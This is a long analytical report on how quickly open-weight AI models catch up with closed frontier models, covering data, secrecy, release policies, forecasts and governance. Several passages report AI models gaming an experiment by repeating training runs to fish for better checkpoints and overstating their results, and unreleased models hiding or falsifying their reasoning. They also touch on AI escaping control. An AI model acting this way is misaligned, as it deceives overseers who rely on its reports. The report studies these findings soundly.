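Followers may find it harder to copy what leaders learn from their customers. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert argues that RL has made access to real users more valuable. Many people now use the programming agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to do their jobs. Lambert calls this the first clear technical area where closed developers can dominate, possibly by applying RL directly to users' feedback.

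Such training would use people's reactions as the reward. An agent would be rewarded when a programmer keeps its change and penalised when the programmer undoes it or asks again. The tasks are realistic because they come from users, who supply new ones every day. A company that publishes its weights misses much of this information, because many people run its models on their own computers or through other hosting companies.

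There is good evidence that this kind of training happens, at least at small companies. Kourabi and Patel say that user data lets Cursor and Windsurf, which make AI tools for programmers, train competitive models without a large developer's resources. In September 2025, Cursor reported a gain from training the model that suggests a programmer's next edit on whether people accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 28% more often.

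That is a useful improvement, but suggested edits are an unusually easy case because people accept or reject them within seconds. A programmer may not discover a mistake in an agent's day of work until weeks later, and may never report it. The result also doesn't show that the model became more capable, since it may only have become better at judging when to offer help. Google has more information than almost anyone about how people use office software, yet Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that Google was not yet using this information to train Gemini on those applications.

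Followers also have substitutes for data from real users. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on prompts that it took from the internet or invented. For V4.1-Flash, it collected complaints and examples of failures from its own employees and rebuilt each situation as an environment, so that the model could practise what it had got wrong. Employees' feedback is less varied than that of millions of customers, but they can report problems in much more detail.

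Companies can also buy usage data. Huang and Wang report prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) for a record of what a user did, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete piece of work. Ten thousand of the cheaper records would cost at most $4.4 million. They also report that a contact at DeepSeek advised the founder of a profitable AI application to sell data instead. Such purchases raise privacy concerns, and old records can't show how users react to a developer's newest model.

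Lambert's argument is therefore plausible, but there is little evidence for a large advantage. If leading developers are gaining a lot from real use, open-weight models should fall further behind on everyday professional work than on benchmarks that anyone can train for.

### A lasting barrier or an engineering cost

Private environments did not hold followers back for long on early agents, so they look more like an engineering task than a lasting barrier. An open-weight model caught up with Claude Opus 4.5, the first agent that experts widely considered reliable, in 4.8 months. Chinese developers did this with little outside data, if Lambert's hosts were telling the truth. If Kourabi and Patel are right about Surge, some of those developers had bought what they needed.

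A follower could also afford the environments and tasks. Buying 100 elaborate replicas at $300,000 each and 20,000 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $50 million, about a third of the cost of renting chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A leader that insisted on exclusive use would pay $200 million or more for the same set. Computing power may be the tighter limit, since Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba was using only about 5% as much computing power to post-train Qwen as to pretrain it.

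Leaks could lower the cost further. Mercor suffered a large data breach in 2026, and ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues that America's advantage in specialised data is disappearing quickly. American law could raise the cost. Dagher points out that almost nothing now restricts sales of training data to Chinese AI developers, and wants the government to ban them.

Followers still seem to have fewer or narrower environments than leaders, which would help explain why GLM-5.2 did so much worse on unfamiliar programs than on public bug fixes. Brand noticed a similar weakness when he used Kimi K3 for his own programming. He found its code simpler and easier to read than that of OpenAI's models, but Codex would then find unusual cases that K3 had missed. He placed K3 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which would make it up to about four months behind. A developer can fix this kind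 of weakness by adding more varied tasks, but must find the gaps first.

The cost will probably rise as agents take on longer work. A test suite can grade a bug fix in minutes, but grading a month-long engineering project or a legal case may take days of an expert's time, and each attempt also takes longer to run. Leaders face the same difficulty, so this alone won't necessarily widen their lead over followers. Their lead would widen if the best graders were their own unreleased models, or customers that followers don't have.

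## Surveys and records of what developers publish and release

Leading developers disclose less about how they build models than they did two years ago. This probably delays followers by months rather than years. Models that stay private could matter more, because followers can't learn from them and outsiders can't tell how far ahead they are. The lag also depends on whether followers keep publishing their own weights, and some have begun to add conditions.

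### How much developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers on openness since 2023. The third edition of their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assesses 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a question about what the company discloses. The indicators include 34 on the resources used to build the company's main model, such as data, computing power and code, 30 on the model itself and its release, and 36 on what happens once people use it.

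The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the first edition's 37. Most frontier developers ended up in the middle:

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and the French developer Mistral 37, while Anthropic and Google lost five or six each. Scores fell partly because the researchers rewrote the index's indicators and raised the standard for several. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

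Much of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers topics that wouldn't help a follower reproduce a rival's results, such as water consumption and whistleblower policies. Information about data, computing power and model design would help, but companies are especially secretive about these. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. That information would help settle whether open-weight models' scores on public benchmarks are inflated.

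Developers that publish weights can still withhold other information. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, both below the average. But their technical reports contain much that a follower can use. DeepSeek's reports on R1 and its base model give the number of weights, the RL algorithm, the number of training problems of each kind and the chip-hours. Its September 2026 report on V4.1-Flash explains how agents build and check training environments. Outsiders can mostly only guess how this process works at the leading American developers.

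The reports leave out the training problems, the environments and some important settings. The DAPO team at first could not match DeepSeek's results by following its paper, but matched them within eight weeks of R1's release, so in that case the missing details caused a fairly short delay.

### Tighter rules on papers

Google DeepMind once published much of the research that the rest of the industry built on. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report, based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had introduced stricter vetting of papers. The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who could not imagine DeepMind now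 publishing "the transformer papers", which introduced the design behind today's language models.

*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* reports that three former scientists said DeepMind was also reluctant to publish work that might help competitors or make its Gemini model look bad. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to advancing research while balancing this against its commercial interests.

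A six-month embargo is longer than followers' lag on most public tests of general ability in late 2026, so a follower that waited for an embargoed paper would usually be too late. The fastest followers must be getting their ideas elsewhere. The embargo probably hurts universities more, since they have fewer other sources.

Younger companies publish little. Xu (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, describes a study by John Ioannidis, who researches scientific practice at Stanford. His team counted papers whose first or corresponding author worked at one of the 317 private AI companies that had been worth over $1 billion at some point up to 2025. More than half the companies had none. OpenAI's papers drew nearly 40% of all the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers.

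The study leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies describe most of their work, so it understates what they disclose. It does show that they gain little from formal publication. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, points out that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent. Google patented parts of the transformer, but nobody pays Google for it, according to Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta.

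Developers may also limit what other people publish about their models. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Such control could hide useful details from developers trying to catch up, and it could make the lag harder to measure, since many of the best estimates rely on outsiders' tests.

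### What secrecy costs a follower

The case histories suggest that secrecy hinders followers less than cost does, partly because followers can learn from an announcement alone which ideas are worth pursuing. Secrecy can still slow them down. If it halved the yearly gain in efficiency, the lag would grow by about three months under the lag formula.

Staff who change jobs also take knowledge with them, and DeepMind has tried to slow this. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that keep some staff from joining rivals for months, with up to a year of paid leave for some senior researchers. After a year, much of what a researcher knows about current training methods will be out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic can't easily do the same, because California, where both are based, doesn't enforce most such clauses.

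Many of these moves are between companies that keep their models closed, so they help the leaders keep up with one another more than they help open-weight developers. But some people move to China. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on agents at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at Tencent in December 2025.

Epoch AI has tested how hard it is to find an unseen training method, though with AI models rather than people. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They picked two models that had not seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Without internet access, each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. This meant coming up with ideas, programming them, running experiments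 and deciding what to try next.

Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to SDPO. On a generous count, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and it had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score more likely by chance. After Owen and Bye corrected for both, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Fable 5 had also repeated runs, "purely to fish for better checkpoints" in its own words. Both models' write-ups overstated how good and original the results were.

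Newer models with prior knowledge of SDPO also fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing it, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several experiments went badly. Knowing how a method works is evidently not enough to get its full benefit, as the DAPO team had also found with R1's algorithm. Followers therefore gain less from a method's publication, and lose less from its secrecy, than one might expect.

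Human teams following a frontier model would probably do better than Sol and Fable 5 did, for several reasons:

- **They know what they are looking for.** Epoch AI's models had to find some improvement, with no hint of what kind. DeepSeek knew that o1 reasoned at length and that OpenAI had trained it with RL.
- **They can run more experiments.** DeepSeek's RL for R1-Zero alone took about 100,000 chip-hours, over 30 times each model's budget in the test.
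- **Only one has to succeed.** If ten companies try to match a result and nine fail, the tenth can still publish the weights.

On the other hand, comparing the models with SDPO overstates how well human researchers do, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked well enough to publish, and most human attempts to improve training presumably produce nothing worth publishing. The test is better evidence about AI agents, which could not yet replace the researchers a follower needs. If agents become able to, a follower short of experts could use them to rediscover secret methods more cheaply. But the leaders would have better agents and more chips to run them on.

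### Models that stay internal

A developer can conceal much more by not releasing a model. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models have been difficult or impossible to control, and some have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it.

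Employees are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining one recent model to improve security.

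The sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can check how large the gap is, but there is some public evidence that it exists. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. Followers can train on the published proofs, but the proofs do not include the failed attempts and reasoning that led to them.

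If followers can't query a model, they can't distil it, test their own model against it, or study what it does well. So if leaders hold models back for longer, the true lag, counted from the leader's internal success, can grow while the measured lag shrinks. The dates below are invented. Compared with the first case, the leader in the second holds its model back for four more months, and the follower finishes three months later because it has no teacher model.

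| | Leader succeeds internally | Leader releases the model | Open-weight model matches it | Measured lag | True lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick release | 1 January | 1 April | 1 August | 4 months | 7 months |
| Slow release | 1 January | 1 August | 1 November | 3 months | 10 months |

If the leader never released the model, the measured lag would have no starting date. Open-weight models might then match every model on the market, and the charts would show a lag of zero, however far ahead the private models were.

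Restricting access has not always held followers back. Moonshot quickly matched Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model, on simulated network attacks. But Moonshot could have learned from other closed models that were for sale, and it would have fewer to learn from if every leading developer kept its best models internal.

Axios also describes a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models to themselves and sell products based on them for fields such as science, mathematics and business. A follower could distil these products but would probably get examples of only the skills those products offer. That might produce open-weight models that match the frontier in a few fields but remain far behind in others.

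Stopping training would have the opposite effect to keeping models internal. If the leading developers stopped and the others continued, the others would catch up, and both the true and the measured lag would shrink.

### Who publishes weights

An open-weight reproduction also requires a follower willing to release its weights. Five developers published many of the most important open-weight models of 2025 and 2026, but most of those developers have also withheld something.

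| Developer | Weights published | Held back or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 (April 2025) | Muse Spark (April 2026) stayed closed |
| Alibaba | Many Qwen models, including Qwen 3 32B and Qwen3.6-27B | Its largest "Max" models, including Qwen4-Max |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, K3 and K3.1 Pro | K3's licence restricts large hosting companies, and Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training |
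| Z.ai | The GLM series, up to GLM-5.3 | It delayed GLM-5.3's weights |
| DeepSeek | R1, V3.2, V4 and others | Training data and environments |

Meta's release policy has changed the most. Meta made the first open-weight model to match GPT-4, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would need to be careful about what it chose to open source. Meta did not release the weights of its next major model after Llama 4.

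Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without publishing its weights, and claimed that it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. This largely continues Alibaba's earlier practice of keeping its Max models closed while publishing smaller ones. If Alibaba's claim is right, Qwen4-Max would count as a quick reproduction if closed models are included, but not if the weights must be public.

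Moonshot has taken a position between open and closed by offering new models as a service shortly before publishing their weights. It launched Kimi K3 on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and published the weights, as promised, by 27 July. That autumn, it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after launch. Delays this short hardly affect the lag, but they give Moonshot a brief monopoly on serving the model. K3's delay also gave the British and American governments time to test the model before anyone could download it. If a developer waited three months, the lag on public tests would roughly double.

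K3's licence has a larger effect on who can make money from the model. A company that sells access to models as a service must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its revenue and its affiliates' together exceed $20 million over any 12 months (clause quoted in Willison, 2026). The technology blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. DeepSeek had released R1 under a far looser licence.

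The clause matters because few people can run K3 themselves. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so just holding them in memory would take 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people will use a hosting company instead, and Moonshot can now set terms for the large ones. Seven companies were offering K3 on OpenRouter within days, most at the same price for input, which may mean the agreements leave little room to undercut Moonshot. The clause would not stop a criminal group or a government with enough chips from downloading the weights and ignoring the licence.

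### Why Chinese developers publish, and what could stop them

Chinese developers have good commercial reasons to publish weights. Many foreign companies would rather not send confidential data to a server in China, but they may be willing to run a Chinese model on their own machines or rent it from an American host. Chinese developers are also short of chips, and publishing weights lets other companies use their own chips to serve users the developers could not.

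The strategy has attracted many users. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026, by volume of text, had open weights, and that Chinese developers had made seven of them. DeepSeek's models received more requests than Google's that month, ending Google's 51-week lead. But OpenRouter counts only its own traffic, and large companies often buy directly from developers, so Chinese models' share of the whole market is probably smaller.

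A follower also loses less by publishing than a leader would. A leader that published its weights would give up its advantage over every rival, while a follower gives away abilities that customers can already buy elsewhere and forces the leader to compete with a cheaper product. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gives only temporary protection when a technology is changing quickly, and that DeepSeek's real advantage was what its team learned. Publishing also earns the team respect, which helps with hiring.

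Some of these reasons would weaken if a Chinese developer had the best model in the world, because releasing it would give away something customers could not get anywhere else. Consistent with this, Alibaba publishes small models, which have many competitors, and sells its strongest one.

The need for revenue could also end the practice of releasing open models. Developers pay to train a model, and then any host can sell it. K3's licence is one response, and higher prices are another. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level. Mozilla identifies this as the first rise in the list price of an open model. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their public shareholders may be less patient than DeepSeek's founder. It is harder to predict how long investors will keep funding these companies.

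The Chinese government has encouraged publication so far. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for a thriving open-source ecosystem, and China gains influence when people around the world use its models. The government could reverse this policy if officials decided the models had become too dangerous, or too valuable to share with the United States.

Developers may also stop publishing weights because of their own safety concerns. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro even though the model is good at attacking networks. Nobody can recall those weights, and outsiders can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Moonshot's decision to remove hacking data from training suggests it takes the problem seriously. If more developers removed such data thoroughly, open-weight models could stay close to the frontier in general ability while falling behind in the most dangerous skills.

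One developer releasing open weights is enough to keep the lag short, provided its model is good. Suppose four Chinese developers are about equally strong, and each has a 50% chance of ending its open-weight releases next year. If they decide independently, the chance that all four stop is $0.5^4 \approx 6\%$. But a government ban would stop them all at once, and a shortage of funds or a serious incident might affect several together, so the real risk is higher than it would be if their decisions were independent.

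### Who could replace them

If Chinese developers stopped publishing, the existing weights would remain available, but the lag would grow until someone else, most likely an American developer, released a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model in early December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If American open-weight developers kept their current pace, the lag would therefore grow from about three months to about six.

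Several American developers have reasons to keep publishing open models even without selling access to them. NVIDIA, which publishes the Nemotron models, profits when more people run AI on its chips, and Amazon rents out computing power. OpenAI published two GPT-oss models in August 2025, both well below the level of its best closed models. Mozilla reports that a major American developer returned to open weights in summer 2026. But a company that sells chips or cloud services also wants closed developers as customers. It may settle for a model that is good enough for most uses rather than pay to match the frontier in every field.

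European developers are further behind. Mistral has published strong open-weight models, although its transparency score fell by more than any other company's in 2025. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, which meets the fully open standard. Public funding also makes the project less vulnerable to changes in investor sentiment. But the consortium's largest model, Apertus, has 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3.

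American and European developers would also be worse off if Chinese developers stopped releasing models. Many public experiments on distillation and RL start from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and often use another Chinese model as the teacher. Without new Chinese models, smaller groups would have to build on ageing ones or weaker alternatives, so the American lag could grow beyond six months.

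## Forecasts and expert judgement

In the first half of 2026, forecasters mostly expected open-weight models to stay several months behind closed ones. Open-weight models then did somewhat better than expected on public benchmarks. But by November, American restrictions and safeguards against distillation were reportedly delaying at least one Chinese developer.

### Three ways to make up for less computing power

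In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could compete by using it more efficiently. These developers could invent better methods faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Ho asked whether each route helps followers more than leaders, because an improvement that everyone shares leaves the tenfold gap in place.

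Ho expects leaders to invent at least as fast as developers with fewer chips, even though those developers have a strong reason to look for savings and lose far less money when a run testing an unusual idea fails. Leaders can test more ideas, and they pay junior researchers about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Companies with a lot of compute also developed most of the major advances, including reasoning models. This track record is the weakest part of the argument, since Ho concedes that the inventors may not have needed so much compute to have these ideas. The RL that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1 would have cost under $300,000 at rental prices, so a follower could have afforded that final step.

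Once one developer shows that something is possible, others try to copy it, but they still have to run experiments and train a new model. Leaders can also copy open-weight developers. Ho cites an economic estimate that a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology spend 10% more on research, and doubts that an effect of this size could offset a tenfold gap. This comparison is weak, as Ho partly acknowledges, because market value doesn't measure training efficiency. A follower also usually has more to learn from a leader than the reverse.

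Ho considers distillation the most promising route. Collecting enough data is feasible. If MiniMax's exchanges with Claude averaged 10,000 tokens, 10 million exchanges would contain 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1. Ho's guess that distillation makes the gap several times smaller is less certain, because the evidence from Olmo 3 and OpenAI's mini models concerns training text and model size, which don't convert directly into compute.

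Ho concludes that followers probably can't make up for the whole tenfold gap, though another breakthrough like reasoning models could change this. Ho also thinks the gap between Chinese and American models is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years.

This argument concerns competing at the frontier, which is harder than staying a short way behind it. Even improvements that everyone shares shorten the lag, because followers reach the leaders' old level sooner. In the lag formula, raising the shared efficiency gain from sixfold to 12-fold a year cuts a 9.6-month lag to 7.7 months.

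Compute savings available only to followers can also multiply. Suppose distillation cuts the compute they need by a factor of three, and copying cuts it by another factor of two. A tenfold gap then shrinks to 1.7-fold, which followers could close in about two months if their compute tripled and efficiency rose sixfold each year. Ho could therefore be right that followers won't catch up, even if they stay only two months behind.

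Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when Moonshot released its weights in November. Moonshot may also have narrowed the compute gap Ho started from. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), the model uses 104 billion of its weights on each token. That is nearly three times as many as R1 uses, so training it on the same amount of text would take nearly three times the compute.

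### Lambert's predictions

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) wrote in February that by far the most likely outcome was for the best open models to stay six to nine months behind the leaders. In mid-2026, Lambert published a longer list of predictions in Interconnects and admitted being surprised that the leaders' much greater resources had not already given them a growing lead.

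The prediction that open models would keep pace on established benchmarks has held up well. The range forecast in February looks too pessimistic for public tests, since Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May. The range fits private benchmarks better. Lambert also expected open models to stay close in coding, because GitHub has plenty of data and programs are easy to check. The evidence is mixed, since GLM-5.2 did well at fixing bugs from a public collection but poorly at rewriting unfamiliar programs.

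Lambert also expects closed models to pull ahead in general usefulness, especially for people who constantly bring them new problems. Lambert thinks benchmarks miss the relevant qualities, so this forecast is hard to check. SemiAnalysis staff prefer Claude Fable 5 to the higher-scoring Kimi K3, which suggests that closed models have such a lead, but not that it is growing. Researchers could test the forecast by having professionals compare open and closed models on their own work every few months, without knowing which is which.

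Customers already use open models heavily. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts them, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. Lambert expected open models to gain ground in repetitive, automated tasks, so closed models could remain better assistants even while open models are heavily used.

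The third prediction was that Chinese developers would be the first to have trouble raising money, perhaps by late 2026, and that this would affect their models three to nine months later. If funding became scarce in December 2026, the effects would appear between March and September 2027, so K3.1 Pro's strong results don't refute the prediction. DeepSeek's price rise in August and the restrictions in K3's licence suggest that developers want more revenue, but needing more revenue is a much milder problem than running out of money.

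Chinese developers also face new limits on computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes an American rule, in force since 19 November, that uses licence requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, that month. The rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely.

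One of these people said that better safeguards against distillation partly caused GLM-5.5's delay. This counts against Lambert's view that changes in access to distillation will not decide how far behind open models are, but it is a single anonymous account of one model. Z.ai also had an alternative in GLM-5.4, which it released on 23 November. GLM-5.4 was built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and Z.ai said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times as large.

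Less frequent releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model came just as close to the frontier. If a developer's models are always two months behind on release day, its best model is five months behind on average with a release every six months, and eight months behind with a release every 12. Other developers could release models in between, unless the same restrictions slow them too.

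### Extending the trend

The simplest forecast comes from Cloutier and colleagues' claim that catch-up time halves with each era. Catch-up took 4.8 or six months in the agentic era, so it would take about two and a half to three months in the next.

This forecast has little support because it rests on only three data points. If the agentic era started with GPT-5.2, the catch-up time most recently fell by only 29%, and another drop of that size would bring it to 4.2 months. Analysts also identify eras in hindsight, so nobody yet knows which model will start the next one or whether matching it will require a large new pretraining run. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the lag has grown since R1, which doesn't fit a steady halving.

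Part of the apparent speed-up may come from leaders releasing models more often. They released one every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agentic era. Followers took 8.5 months to match o1 and only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, but at those rates their lag grew from about two closed releases to nearly three.

In a June 2026 blog post, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, measured how far open models had trailed closed ones on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Dborin fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag and extended it, which gave a lag of zero around 3 December 2026.

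Dborin did not take this date very seriously. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. The coding lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but most of the others had grown moderately. The headline index therefore did not show the large difference between coding and other subjects.

Forecasts of open models' lag depend as much on the type of curve fitted as on the data. If the lag falls from eight months to four in a year, a straight line and a curve that halves every year both fit the two measurements exactly. On the straight line, the lag reaches zero a year later and open models lead after that. On the halving curve, the lag is two months a year later and never reaches zero.

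In October, open models came closest to fulfilling the forecast. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's model scored 55 on the index when it launched on 23 October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public.

On 3 December, the gap was clearly above zero. Raschka put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on Artificial Analysis' separate Progress Index. On the Intelligence Index, which Dborin had used, EconoTimes reported that it was about 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. K3.1 Pro scored 46 to 47 on that index, down from 55 in October, probably because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, as Raschka notes it does between versions. Such changes make it hard to forecast a gap on this index even a few months ahead.

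### Leaders that use AI to improve AI

Leaders might pull away by using their strongest models to speed up their own research, an effect that Ho considered modest in April.

The best evidence that AI's contribution to AI development has grown comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Estimates of the current pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on the analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models.

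Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains:

1. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour, $L$, and compute for experiments, $C$. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery is proportional to $\sqrt{L \times C}$. With the same compute, tripling the speed takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times.
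3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the gain in labour has to keep growing. Cotra puts it at about tenfold now.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate a 12-fold gain. But the second step of the calculation squares any error in the first. If methods were improving only 1.5 times as fast, the labour required would be just 2.25 times as great by the same calculation.

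OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that the agents, also without help, succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that serves models. OpenAI says humans are still central to the work.

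Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these results are far below what benchmarks imply. Naam compares estimates of the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time. The estimates from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own research and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon do research alone. It is weaker evidence against the acceleration METR found, since agents can save researchers a lot of time on short tasks.

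Followers can use AI for research too. They can rent the leaders' public models or run open-weight ones that are only a few months behind, and DeepSeek already has agents build its training environments. Cost may limit them more than access. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and some used up to $23,000. A follower with 300 researchers each using $2,400 a day would spend $180 million over 250 working days, more than the roughly $140 million needed to rent chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Running its own models would be cheaper but would tie up scarce chips.

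Whether the lag grows or shrinks depends on how much each side speeds up. Suppose a follower starts four months behind and the leader then doubles its pace.

| Follower's pace, compared with before | Lag after one year |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 months |
| 1.4 times as fast | 5.6 months |
| Twice as fast | 2 months |

If the leader and follower both double their pace, the lag halves, because the follower makes the same progress in half the time. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration from about October 2025. If followers had kept their old pace, the lag should have grown substantially by late 2026, but on public tests of general ability it had not grown. Followers therefore probably sped up too, whether through their own use of AI or by learning from the leaders' faster progress.

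A growing lead could go unnoticed because leaders may be using their fastest gains in unreleased models, and followers may be gaining more on public tests than on unfamiliar work. Anthropic appears to think that followers could benefit from knowing more about its research. It redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

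If progress kept accelerating, a constant lag would mean a wider gap in ability. At twice the old pace, a four-month lag covers as much progress as eight months did. Cotra and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, both warn that a simple extrapolation leads to AI largely improving itself within about a year. If that happened, a follower four months behind could be using models far weaker than the leader's.

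## What the speed of reproduction means for governing the spread of capabilities

When only closed models have a dangerous capability, their developers can monitor who uses it, refuse requests and close accounts. They lose that control once an open-weight model has the same capability. The time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model with the capability is called the adaptation window, because society can use it to prepare. A window of four to seven months, as in hacking, is too short to complete many defensive projects, so the most helpful policies give defenders an early start or let them work faster.

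### The adaptation window

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments should concentrate on using it well. Toner expects attempts to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely to fail, because reproducing any given capability keeps getting cheaper. A government can track the most advanced models, since few companies can afford to train them. But to stop novices from getting help with an attack on the power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

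To lengthen the window, Toner suggests that developers delay open releases and that researchers forecast dangerous capabilities so that defenders can start work before those capabilities appear. Toner warns that the window may still be too short if AI advances very quickly. The argument covers misuse by people, and Toner is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

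Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, make a similar case. They cite an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, too many for rules on developers to be enough. They describe three ways to reduce the harm from a capability that has already spread. For cyberattacks on infrastructure, society can make attacks harder or riskier to attempt, for example by detecting intrusions and prosecuting attackers across borders. It can also stop more attempts from succeeding, and limit the damage from those that succeed with spare capacity and plans for rapid repair.

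AISI applies the idea to hacking, treating the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. It concludes that they have only a short time before similar skills may become available without the same safeguards.

### A nine-month job

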